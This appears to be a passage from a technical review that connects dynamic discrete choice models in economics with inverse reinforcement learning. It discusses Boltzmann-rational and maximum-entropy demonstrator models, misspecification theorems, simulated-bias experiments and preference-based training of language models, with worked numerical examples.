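Another option is to assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping the labels of the actions leaves the joint distribution of the shocks unchanged. Choices then depend on payoffs and not on labels. In the marriage application, a partial version of this restriction, which allows only rotations and reversals of the list of options, narrowed the bounds by about two-thirds for δ up to 1 and by about half at δ = 10. With δ = 0.01, the gain from a degree was again negative only for some early cohorts and positive only for later ones, so the original finding holds under this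 restriction.

Exchangeability would probably help less in the bus model. With two actions, it makes the distribution of the shock difference symmetric. The researcher could then use replacement probabilities below 7 per cent to learn about the opposite tail as well, but she still could not learn how far out the shocks in either tail lie. Exchangeability is also harder to defend in this model, since there is no reason to expect a failed component and a shortage of spare engines to follow the same distribution. Limits on the size of rare shocks would narrow the bounds more, and the repair diaries might support them. If the worst breakdown in ten years cost the company a few thousand dollars, a distribution in which Zurcher regularly faces much larger shocks is implausible.

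## The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator as a dynamic logit model

Engineers often want a machine to do a task whose goal they cannot write down precisely, such as cleaning a table. Reward learning from demonstrations gets around this by inferring the goal from examples. A program records what a person does in each state and searches for a reward function, a score for every state and action, that would explain the behaviour. It can then look for high-scoring actions in situations the person never faced. Researchers also call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds the behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want from a route. (The second author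 is the Rust of the bus paper.)

A reward function is what dynamic choice models call a flow payoff. Early methods looked for rewards under which the demonstrations were optimal, but real demonstrations contain lapses and reflect influences the program does not record. Many later methods therefore assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of λ times the action's value. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) applies the same rule to other kinds of feedback, such as comparing two trajectories or correcting a robot's movement.

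### Entropy in place of shocks

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents the best-known version of this model, deriving it from the principle of maximum entropy without mentioning shocks. Suppose a program knows how much time, distance and climbing a driver's trips involve on average. Many decision rules would produce the same averages. Under the principle, the program chooses the most random of these rules, because choosing any other would mean assuming some regularity that the averages do not show. Entropy measures this randomness, and for a single choice it is −Σ p(a|x) ln p(a|x).

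The 2008 version measured the entropy, or randomness, of whole trajectories, which in an uncertain environment includes randomness the person does not control. Suppose one action has a sure outcome and another leads by a coin toss to one of two outcomes, all three equally good. Maximising trajectory entropy makes the person choose the coin toss two-thirds of the time, because its outcome is unpredictable. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced this measure with causal entropy, which adds up only the randomness of the person's own choices, so she picks the coin toss half the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that causal entropy conditions only on what the person knows when she acts.

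Maximising causal entropy while matching the averages gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum of the features serves as the reward. The resulting decision rule is also the best one for a person who receives this reward plus a bonus of σ times the entropy of her choice in each period. In state x she solves

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_a p(a\mid x)\,v(x,a)\;-\;\sigma\sum_a p(a\mid x)\ln p(a\mid x)$$

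with probabilities that add up to 1. At the optimum, v(x,a) − σ ln p(a|x) must be the same for every action, since otherwise she could gain by shifting some probability from one action to another. Therefore

$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{\exp[\lambda\,v(x,a)]}{\sum_b\exp[\lambda\,v(x,b)]},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

and substituting these probabilities back gives a maximum of σ log Σ exp[v(x,a)/σ]. These are the logit and log-sum formulas of the dynamic logit. The two models therefore have the same Bellman equation, and with the same flow payoffs and discount factor they assign the same probability to every action in every state.

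The entropy bonus equals the average shock to the chosen action. In the dynamic logit, the shock to an action averages −σ ln p(a|x) when the person chooses it. Suppose she picks one action 88 per cent of the time and another 12 per cent, with σ = 1. The shock to the rarer action averages about 2.1 when she picks it, because only a large shock could have made it the better choice. The shock to the common action averages 0.13 when she picks it. Weighting these averages by how often she picks each action gives 0.37, which is the entropy of the choice.

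Estimation also works the same way. Rawat and Rust show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the likelihood is highest when the features of the predicted behaviour match those of the demonstrations, which is the condition that the entropy method starts from. The standard algorithm solves the Bellman equation for one set of weights, compares the features, adjusts the weights and repeats, with the same inner and outer loops that Rust used for the buses. The changes in payoffs that leave every choice unchanged also appear in reward learning, where they are called "potential-based reward shaping".

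Several recent papers treat inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice as one field. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) calls their equivalence a "folk theorem", credits a 2015 paper with noticing it first, and gives a single problem statement for both. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also develops methods for the two together. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says they have almost identical probabilistic structures but completely different vocabularies.

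### A second model with the same name

Some researchers use "Boltzmann rationality" for a different model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term for a person who applies the exponential rule to optimal values, and they list causal entropy separately. The value of an action is then

$$v^*(x,a)=u(x,a)+\beta\sum_{x'}\max_b v^*(x',b)\,p(x'\mid x,a)$$

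with a plain maximum where the dynamic logit has a log-sum. Rawat and Rust trace this version to a Bayesian method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. In this optimal-value model, the person values each action as if she would behave perfectly from the next period on. When the next period comes, she is as noisy as before.

The models differ when actions lead to different numbers of options. Suppose a person with λ = 1 and no discounting chooses between A, which leads to a single option worth 1, and B, which leads to a choice between two options worth 1 each.

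| | Dynamic logit | Optimal-value model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of choosing A | 1 | 1 |
| Value of choosing B | 1 + ln 2 = 1.69 | 1 |
| Probability of B | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability of ending with each of B's options | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Suppose people choose B half the time, and a learner knows that A's option is worth 1 but has to infer what B's options are worth. If she assumes a dynamic logit, the even split implies that B's value is also 1. Two options worth w each give B a value of w + ln 2, so she infers that w is 0.31. If the people follow the optimal-value model, the true value of w is 1, and her estimate is 0.69 too low because she assumed they had counted a benefit from future shocks.

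The error in w is ln 2/λ, so it falls as λ rises and is 0.07 at λ = 10. A higher λ does not affect the disagreement about behaviour. The dynamic logit predicts B two-thirds of the time at any λ, because the benefit of the extra option shrinks in proportion to the noise.

The problem is much worse in long tasks. Suppose B instead leads to ten successive two-way choices, and each of the 1,024 complete paths is worth 1 in total. The dynamic logit predicts that people choose B 99.9 per cent of the time, while the optimal-value model still predicts half. If people do choose B half the time, a learner who assumes the dynamic logit with λ = 1 will infer that each path through B is worth −5.9 instead of 1.

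In the bus model, the choice between the dynamic logit and the optimal-value model hardly matters, because Zurcher always has the same two actions and usually keeps the engine. In the two-state example, the dynamic logit gives payoffs of 6.67 for keeping a new engine and 4.27 for keeping an old one, while the optimal-value model gives 6.75 and 4.36. The extra running cost of an old engine is 2.40 in both. As with different shock distributions, both models fit the choice probabilities exactly.

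Rawat and Rust criticize the optimal-value model for giving paths with fewer branches a higher probability than equally good paths with more branches. In the table, the path through A has probability 1/2 and each path through B has probability 1/4. This is a fault if B's two options differ in ways that the person cares about and the learner cannot observe. If the options are copies of each other, 1/2 is the more sensible prediction for the probability of choosing B, and the dynamic logit is wrong.

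### Noise that ignores difficulty

Like additive separability with a common F, a single λ for every state implies that noise does not grow with the stakes. It also implies that people are as careful with hard comparisons as with easy ones.

Shoppers choosing between two phone contracts, one $20 cheaper than the other, might pick the cheaper one 98 per cent of the time when each contract has a single price, but only 70 per cent of the time when the price depends on several fees. A learner with a constant λ would infer a reward difference of 3.9/λ in the first case and 0.85/λ in the second, and conclude that the same $20 matters 4.6 times as much when the prices are simple.

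*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes the rationality coefficient a function of the state, the reward-learning counterpart of a shock scale σ(x). This would let the learner attribute the 70 per cent to confusing prices. As with σ(x), the learner would need outside information, such as the assumption that a dollar is worth the same in both cases, to rule out a weaker interest in money.

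### Errors that people repeat

In a Boltzmann-rational model, conditional independence means that people repeat their mistakes only by chance. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates this with a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A for four days. A Boltzmann-rational model with known rewards still predicts with high confidence that she will take B on the fifth day, because it assumes that her next action is independent of her earlier ones given the current state.

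Their alternative is a person who makes one noisy choice of a complete decision rule and then sticks to it. The probability of a rule π is

$$p(\pi)\propto\exp[\lambda J(\pi)]$$

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following that rule. A second ingredient, chosen by the modeller, sets how predictable each rule tends to be before rewards are considered. After watching a few actions, the program gives more weight to the rules that would have produced them. In the example, it soon expects route A.

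This resembles the permanent unobserved types in economists' models, except that economists estimate how common each type is from many people's behaviour, whereas Laidlaw and Dragan calculate it from the reward. They therefore need no human data in advance if they know the reward. There are far too many possible decision rules to list, so they approximate by training a neural network to turn a short list of random numbers into a rule. Inferring someone's rule then means inferring her numbers.

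Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare soup together in a small kitchen. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate a separate set of human games, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. They then used each model to train a robot partner, and tested the partners with a simulated human. Partners trained with the new model did consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann-rational one. Surprisingly, letting a partner remember the human's earlier actions made little difference.

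This is strong evidence against independent errors in that game, but only indirect evidence about reward learning, because Laidlaw and Dragan supplied the reward and left inferring it to later work. They argue that if a model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it will not recover the right reward when it is unknown.

Whether errors persist from day to day also affects how much a learner can conclude from repeated choices. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner believes that one route is better by 2 units, with A and B equally likely to be the better one. If each day's noise is independent, four days on route A raise the odds that A is better to about 3,000 to 1. If the walker made one noisy choice with the same λ and then kept to it, the odds rise to about 7 to 1 after the first day and stay there.

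### Similar trajectories as separate options

When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the dynamic logit treats complete trajectories as the recursive logit treats routes, so IIA holds between them. Each trajectory is a separate option, with probability proportional to the exponential of λ times its total reward, however similar it is to the others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *LESS is More* that this is awkward for robots, because a robot arm can follow a continuum of slightly different paths.

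They tested the assumption on volunteers recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. The control group had one path on the left and one equally long path on the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. A second group had the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The control result implies odds of about 0.9 for the left path against any one right path, so the Boltzmann model predicts that 0.9/(0.9 + 3), or 23 per cent, of the second group will go left, but 41 per cent did.

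Bobu and colleagues' own model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many others resemble it:

$$p(\xi)\propto\frac{\exp[R(\xi)]}{\sum_{\xi'}s(\xi,\xi')}$$

R(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ, and s(ξ,ξ′) measures how similar its features are to those of ξ′. LESS treats the three right paths as copies of one another, so it predicts that 47.5 per cent of people will still go left. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from this one. With only 37 people in the second group, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the true share could be well below 47.5 per cent. The result also does not distinguish LESS from the optimal-value model, which makes the same prediction if people first decide whether to go left or right.

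Under the Boltzmann model, how much a learner infers from a demonstration depends on how many other trajectories resemble it. If many good trajectories do, the model gives the person's choice a low probability even under the right reward, so the learner treats it as weak evidence, which Bobu and colleagues call under-learning. If few do, the learner treats the choice as strong evidence, which they call over-learning. In simulations with known rewards, the model that generated the demonstrations, whether LESS or Boltzmann, recovered the reward better than the other.

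A program cannot consider every path of a real robot arm, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of paths. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide an arm carrying a coffee mug, then inferred their preferences using different samples. When people had to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model from single demonstrations with samples of up to 100 paths. With larger samples the difference disappeared, and when the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They did not know the participants' true rewards, so they could measure consistency but not accuracy. LESS also depends on the learner's list of features, which it uses to decide which paths are similar.

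### Careful people and people who care

Only the product of λ and the reward affects behaviour, so a learner who sets λ to 1 measures rewards in units of the person's noise. This is usually harmless for a robot that serves one person. Skalse and Abate show that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of all decision rules unchanged, so the robot would still choose the same rule.

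The problem arises when a robot has to weigh one person's rewards against another's. As with groups that have different shock scales, a common λ makes erratic people seem indifferent. Suppose two people share a thermostat. One prefers a warm room by 2 units and has a λ of 0.5, and the other prefers a cool room by 1.5 units and has a λ of 1. If λ is set to 1 for both, the inferred preferences are 1 and 1.5, so a robot that adds them up chooses the cool room, although the true rewards favor the warm one. The first person cares more about the temperature but loses because he adjusts the thermostat less consistently. Comparing strengths of preference between people is hard under any method, but assuming a common λ fixes the comparison without any discussion of how it should be made.

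### Are the shocks good for anyone?

In Rust's model, the shocks are part of Zurcher's utility, so economists include them when they calculate welfare. Most reward-learning researchers treat the same randomness as error. They want the robot to learn what the person was trying to do, then do it without those errors.

A commuter with λ = 1 has a fast route worth 1 and a slow route worth 0, so he takes the slow route on 27 per cent of mornings. A designer is considering a navigation system that would always take the fast route.

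If the commuter has good reasons that the designer cannot see, such as an errand, having both routes is worth ln(e + 1), or 1.31, and the system would leave him 0.31 worse off each morning. If he takes the slow route by mistake, he gets only 0.73 on average, and the system would leave him 0.27 better off. The designer has the same data in both cases, but she should take over only if he is making mistakes.

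A third interpretation is that the commuter values randomness itself, which is the literal reading of the entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would care about the entropy of their own choices. They also mention Matějka and McKay's account, in which people must spend effort to learn which option is best, and the entropy term represents that effort. A navigation system that supplied the information could then help the commuter without choosing for him. Rawat and Rust note that this theory covers single choices and would be harder to apply to sequences of choices. The original maximum-entropy argument supports none of these interpretations, because it concerns what the learner does not know and not the commuter's welfare.

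Choices between menus can show how the commuter himself regards the noise. Suppose he must choose the night before whether to commit to the fast route or keep both routes open, and λ = 1 for this choice too.

| Source of the noise | Actual value of keeping both open | Chance that he keeps both open |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons, which he expects | 1.31 | 58% |
| Mistakes, which he does not expect | 0.73 | 50% |
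| Mistakes, which he expects | 0.73 | 43% |

The first row is the dynamic logit, and the second is the optimal-value model. Neither model allows for the third row, which describes someone who knows his weaknesses. A commuter who pays to remove the slow route gives evidence that he regards taking it as a mistake. Keeping both routes open is weaker evidence that he has good reasons for taking the slow one, because people can misjudge how well they will choose.

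The designer could also ask the commuter why he took the slow route, or see whether he takes it less often when he has more time to decide. Rust had such explanations from Zurcher, who could point to failed components and full service bays. An Overcooked player who repeats a wasteful move probably has no such reason. Most behaviour outside games probably reflects both good reasons and mistakes, and λ measures only their combined effect. The designer can leave the two mixed if she wants to imitate the commuter, but she has to separate them to help him.

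## Errors in inferred rewards when the demonstrator model is wrong

A learner who assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational can nearly always find a reward that fits the data, even if the assumption is false. How wrong that reward is depends on how the demonstrator departs from the model and which rewards the learner considers. Published results seem to conflict, since some theorems show that a tiny departure can reverse the inferred preferences, while in some experiments the error shrinks steadily as the model improves.

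### Departures that do no harm

Skalse and Abate describe the problem with two functions. Let g turn a person's true reward R* into her actual behaviour, and let f be the function that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R̂ that satisfies

$$f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$$

They ask for which g this R̂ is still good enough, by two standards. The lenient standard requires R̂ and R* to have the same best decision rules. The strict one requires them to rank all decision rules the same way by expected total reward, which matters if a robot cannot carry out the best rule and has to choose between worse ones.

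Two rewards give the same ranking if and only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying it by a positive number, adding payoffs that leave every choice unchanged (the h(x) terms of the bus example), moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, or a combination of these.

For the optimal-value model, in which p(a|x) is proportional to exp[λv*(x,a)], the lenient standard holds for exactly those people who choose every action with some probability and satisfy

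$$\arg\max_a p(a\mid x)=\arg\max_a v^*(x,a)\quad\text{in every state } x$$

The learner infers values from the logarithms of the observed choice probabilities, so the most common action gets the highest inferred value. The learner therefore identifies the best action whatever form the noise takes, as long as the best action is also the most common.

The strict standard holds only if

$$p(a\mid x)\propto\exp[\psi(R^*)\,v^*(x,a)],\qquad \psi(R^*)>0$$

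The learner can therefore have λ wrong by any factor. The true λ can depend on the person's reward but must be the same in every state. Likewise, a wrong σ is the only departure from the dynamic logit that always preserves the ranking. A learner who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no such margin for error under either standard.

The table applies these theorems to a learner who assumes the optimal-value model. "Yes" means that the result holds for every possible reward.

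| How the person actually differs | Best decision rule still correct? | Full ranking still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A different λ, the same in every state | Yes | Yes |
| λ varies between states | Yes | No |
| Independent normal shocks of equal spread | Yes | No |
| Shocks to one action are more spread out | No | No |
| Similar actions share their shocks | No | No |
| A different discount factor | No | No |

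A learner who assumes Gumbel shocks can rank decisions wrongly when the shocks are normal. Suppose a person makes one decision correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and each of three others correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a robot can take over either the one or the three. In standard deviations of the shock difference, the learner values the single decision at 3.81 and the three together at 3.63. The true values are 3.09 and 3.84, so the robot takes over the single decision when it should take over the other three.

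Shared shocks can even make the learner wrong about which action is best. Suppose buying from either engine supplier is slightly better than keeping the engine, and the two suppliers share all their shocks. The demonstrator then splits replacements between the suppliers, so keeping the engine is the most common action even though it is the worst, and the learner concludes that it is the best.

### Small errors and opposite rewards

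These theorems treat a slightly wrong reward the same as a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error with a distance called STARC. From all the rewards that differ from R only by choice-neutral payoffs or by moving reward between outcomes, they take the one with the smallest sum of squares and divide it by its length. If s(R) is the result, the distance is

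$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert$$

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all decision rules the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. If the rewards are at right angles, it is 0.71. The paper gives about 0.5, which is the value for 60 degrees. A small distance guarantees that a robot loses only a small share of the true reward at stake when it switches to a decision rule that the inferred reward rates at least as highly. If the distance is large, some such switch would lose a large share.

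A model f is ε-robust to a person g if the learner's error is never more than ε. The definition also requires that the error would be at most ε if the model were right, that the model can produce everything the person might do, and that f and g differ. For the Boltzmann models, this means the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of her own.

Usually, though, people call a model nearly right if its choice probabilities are nearly right, and that puts almost no limit on the error in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner considers all rewards of a given size, then for any continuous model, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can exceed any level below 1, however small the error in the choice probabilities.

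Suppose one person prefers tea to coffee by 0.02 and another prefers coffee to tea by 0.02, both with λ = 1. The first chooses tea 50.5 per cent of the time and the second 49.5 per cent. The distance between their preferences is 1 because they are opposite, but an error of one percentage point in the choice probability is enough to mistake one person for the other.

A learner who wants to ignore people who hardly care has to set a minimum reward size after removing choice-neutral payoffs. Otherwise, those payoffs can make a reward arbitrarily large while the preference that affects behaviour stays at 0.02. She also needs a maximum size, because very strong preferences all produce nearly certain choices. With both limits and a known λ, small errors in the probabilities imply small errors in the reward, provided the person's own reward is within the limits.

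The 2024 results on wrong parameters are even more pessimistic. If the learner has the discount factor slightly wrong and considers all rewards, she cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. Suppose a person with β = 0.98 can take a detour that is worth 1 to her immediately and nothing later. A learner who assumes β = 0.99 can fit the person's behaviour with any rewards for the two periods that have a total discounted value of 1, such as −989 now and 1,000 next period. At the person's own discount factor, these rewards are worth −989 + 980 = −9, so a robot that combined them with that discount factor would avoid the detour.

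A learner's wrong belief about transitions has the same effect. Skalse and Abate use the example of a person on a slippery grid, where a step to the right moves her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose she gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. A step to the right is then worth 1 on average, so she tends to go right. A learner who thinks the grid is not slippery concludes that she likes moving straight right, although she dislikes it.

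This example does not arise if the reward depends only on the state and action, as a flow payoff does. The general problem remains, because payoffs that cancel under one transition process may not cancel under another.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any data set, a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person strongly favours intervals around the actions in the data, which are so narrow that their total probability is small. Such data would therefore hardly ever occur, and Hong and colleagues reasonably call the construction adversarial.

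Their main result covers rewards described by a list of parameters θ. It assumes that one θ fits best, and that the log-likelihood is strongly concave in θ, which means that it always curves downwards at a rate of at least some c > 0. Then

$$E\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;E_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\hat p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities p* and the probabilities p̂ that the learner's model predicts at the true θ*. The average covers only the states the person visits, so the model's errors in other states do not affect it.

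With unlimited data, no model can fit better than the person's true choice probabilities, and the learner's model at θ* fits worse than they do by exactly the divergence. Moving from θ* to the best-fitting θ̂ can therefore improve the fit by at most the divergence. If θ* and θ̂ are a distance m apart, strong concavity implies that the improvement is at least cm²/2, so m² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

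The bound loosens as c shrinks. In a one-off choice between two options with λ = 1 and one unknown payoff gap, c is p(1 − p) at the largest gap the learner considers. The multiplier 2/c is 19 if that gap is 2, 113 if it is 4, and about 6,000 if it is 8. As in the bus data, near-certain choices provide little information about the strength of preferences.

Strong concavity can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues describe someone on a small grid who prefers to go up when the reward parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between. An observer who sees her go up cannot tell whether the parameter is low or high, however good the model is.

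They also derive bounds on the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about transitions. The bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound is 500, which is far too large to be informative.

### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

If the learner can change the reward without changing any choice, the log-likelihood is flat in that direction, so it is not strongly concave and c cannot be positive. The detour and slippery-grid examples both rely on such changes. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside as a separate issue, while Skalse and Abate show that it makes otherwise small errors dangerous.

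The two papers also measure error differently. The tea drinker and the coffee drinker have payoff gaps of 0.02 and −0.02, so their squared distance is 0.0016, but their STARC distance is 1. A robot that serves coffee to the tea drinker gets her preference backwards, but she loses only 0.02 in payoff per cup. Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance because two rewards can be close by this measure and rank options in opposite orders, or be far apart and rank them the same way.

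The guarantees also differ. Hong and colleagues bound an average over data sets, whereas Skalse and Abate require the error to be small for every reward the learner considers, so a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a model can fail this test and still work for most people. In the detour example, a learner biased toward small or simple rewards would correctly infer a benefit of 1 now and nothing later.

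Which result applies therefore depends mainly on the rewards the learner considers. If she knows what a driver cares about and needs to estimate only a few weights, Hong and colleagues' conditions may hold, and she can check them by varying the weights. If she trains a neural network that can assign almost any reward to any state, her setting is closer to Skalse and Abate's. Restricting the reward helps only if the person's true reward satisfies the restriction.

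### Simulated people with known biases

The main experiments on this problem date from 2021 and 2022 and use small tasks. Most use simulated people so that researchers know the true reward.

Hong and colleagues tested their predictions in three versions of an 8-by-4 grid. A simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, while avoiding lava. Moves slipped in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. The learner had to infer only the value of the goal, using a dynamic logit as its model of the person. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence between model and person, and small divergences produced only small errors.

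They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here the learner had to infer where the pad was. They trained a program to imitate the pooled play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. They then moved the learner's model of the player step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation, and the inferred location became more accurate as the model did.

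These results are encouraging but come from favourable cases. Each task has a single unknown parameter, so there are few wrong rewards to confuse with the right one. The human test also improves the model by mixing in the correct behaviour, whereas a researcher who adds a plausible bias to her model may move it further from the correct behaviour.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found much worse results with larger departures. They simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, overconfident about their control over events, or biased in other ways, and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann behaviour with λ = 10. Their Boltzmann person differs from both versions described earlier because she values the future as if she expects to make mistakes.

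One test used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner's score was the average of −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that starts with all 64 rewards equally likely and learns nothing scores ln 64, or about 4.16. A learner that assumed Boltzmann behaviour could score worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its initial beliefs.

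In a small grid world, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to see a larger one farther away. A learner who assumes she considered both concludes that the distant reward is not much larger.

These findings are consistent with the bound of Hong and colleagues, which allows large errors when the model is far from the truth. The score also penalizes confident mistakes, and a λ of 10 probably made the learner too confident.

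A learner with an approximate model of the demonstrator's bias often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann behaviour. This was usually the case when the learner knew the type of bias but not its strength, and when it treated a short planning horizon as heavy discounting, or the reverse.

When the learner has the correct model of the demonstrator, the demonstrator's biases can make the reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so the learner gained only 0.004 nats of information about the reward out of a possible 1.39. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the learner gained 0.70 nats.

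### Estimating λ instead of fixing it

Skalse and Abate's theorems imply that a wrong λ does not change the ranking of decision rules, but they assume unlimited data and a learner that can rescale the reward freely. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating λ can seriously harm reward learning. Their learner received five pieces of feedback and chose from a fixed list of 1,000 rewards, so it could not always make up for a wrong λ by rescaling.

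With little data, the λ a learner assumes determines how much she trusts each choice. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that A is better than B by 1 unit and that B is better than A by 1 unit. A is actually better, and the demonstrator's λ is 0.5. In five comparisons, he picks B at least three times with probability 28 per cent. If he picks it exactly three times, a learner who assumes the correct λ puts the odds that B is better at only 1.6 to 1. A learner who assumes λ = 5 puts the odds at 148 to 1 and is unlikely to look for more evidence.

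Ghosal and colleagues estimated λ in a separate calibration phase. They told a simulated person which reward to pursue, collected five responses for each of four rewards, and found the λ that best fit those responses. Knowing the reward let them separate λ from the strength of preferences. The learner then inferred a new reward from five demonstrations, five comparisons, or five decisions about when to stop a robot.

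When the person was very noisy, the learner using the estimated λ did much better than one that assumed λ = 1, and about as well as one that used the true value. Underestimating λ did less harm than overestimating it, because a low λ makes the learner cautious. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever λ the learner assumes.

Estimating λ also helped when simulated people had systematic biases, and in a study with real users. The estimated λ can keep the learner from giving biased behaviour too much weight, though it does not correct the bias. Calibration can be inaccurate, because people may be more or less careful when they pursue an assigned goal than when they pursue their own.

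The value of λ matters even more when the learner combines different kinds of feedback. A person may answer comparisons carefully but give clumsy demonstrations with an awkward remote control. Using one λ for both gives the demonstrations too much weight, and rescaling the reward can't correct this. Ghosal and colleagues also found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when λ was low and less informative when it was high.

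Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer both the reward and the whole behavioural model from the same data.

### Preferences between answers from language models

Developers of language models often show an annotator two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. This is a dynamic logit with two actions and no future. If the answers are worth R₁ and R₀, the logit formula becomes

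$$\Pr[\text{annotator prefers answer 1}]=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-\lambda(R_1-R_0)]}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, usually with λ = 1. Since the choice has no later consequences, a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions cannot distort the inferred reward. The Gumbel assumption still enters through the link function, the logistic curve that turns a reward difference into a probability.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, allows the link to be any increasing curve Φ. He still assumes that the shocks are additive and have the same distribution for every prompt and pair of answers. Like Norets and Tang in the bus model, he drops only the assumption about the shape of the shock distribution.

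His aim is a better language model, so he does not need to estimate the reward separately. The ideal model maximises average reward while staying within a set distance of a reference model. For the usual measure of that distance, it chooses answer a to prompt x with probability

$$p^*(a\mid x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\exp[R(x,a)/t]$$

where t depends on how far the model may move. Taking logarithms shows that the reward difference between two answers is t times the difference in ln(p*/p_ref). If the developer knows how the ideal model changes the probabilities of two answers, she can therefore predict how often annotators prefer one to the other, except for the unknown link, which also absorbs t.

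Direct Preference Optimization, a standard training method, assumes a logistic link and selects the model that best predicts the annotators' choices. Kallus's simplest alternative finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate model, then picks the candidate with the best fit. A second version estimates the link by regression so that small errors in the estimate have little effect, and a third is based on ranking.

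Comparisons among three answers make it possible to learn the unknown link. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time and B to C 90 per cent of the time. The reward difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so they should prefer A to C 98.8 per cent of the time with a logistic link and 99.5 per cent with a normal one. Kallus proves that with enough variety among the answers, such sums determine the rewards up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. The limit on the distance from the reference model then fixes the scale, so the developer does not need to know λ.

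If the ideal model is one of the candidates and other conditions hold, the first method converges to it as the data grow. Kallus also proves convergence rates for the other two methods. He runs experiments on synthetic data and on a Qwen3 language model trained on a public preference dataset, and presents them as a proof of concept that illustrates the methods' robustness to a wrong link.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) modifies an earlier method of reinforcement learning with preferences so that it no longer requires a known link function. It also describes a more radical approach that treats training as a game and doesn't assume that preferences come from an underlying reward.

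Leaving the link unknown can also account for some differences between annotators. Suppose all annotators share the same rewards, but half have λ = 2 and half have λ = 0.2, and each comparison goes to a random annotator. Reward differences of 1, 2 and 4 then produce majorities of 72, 79 and 84 per cent. A developer who assumes a logistic link with λ = 1 infers differences of 0.92, 1.33 and 1.69, badly underestimating the largest. But the majority still rises with the reward difference along a single curve, which Kallus's method can learn.

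This fails if the noise depends on the prompt, for example because annotators judge jokes reliably and mathematical proofs poorly. No single curve then fits both, and the developer mistakes difficult comparisons for weak preferences, as in the phone contract example.

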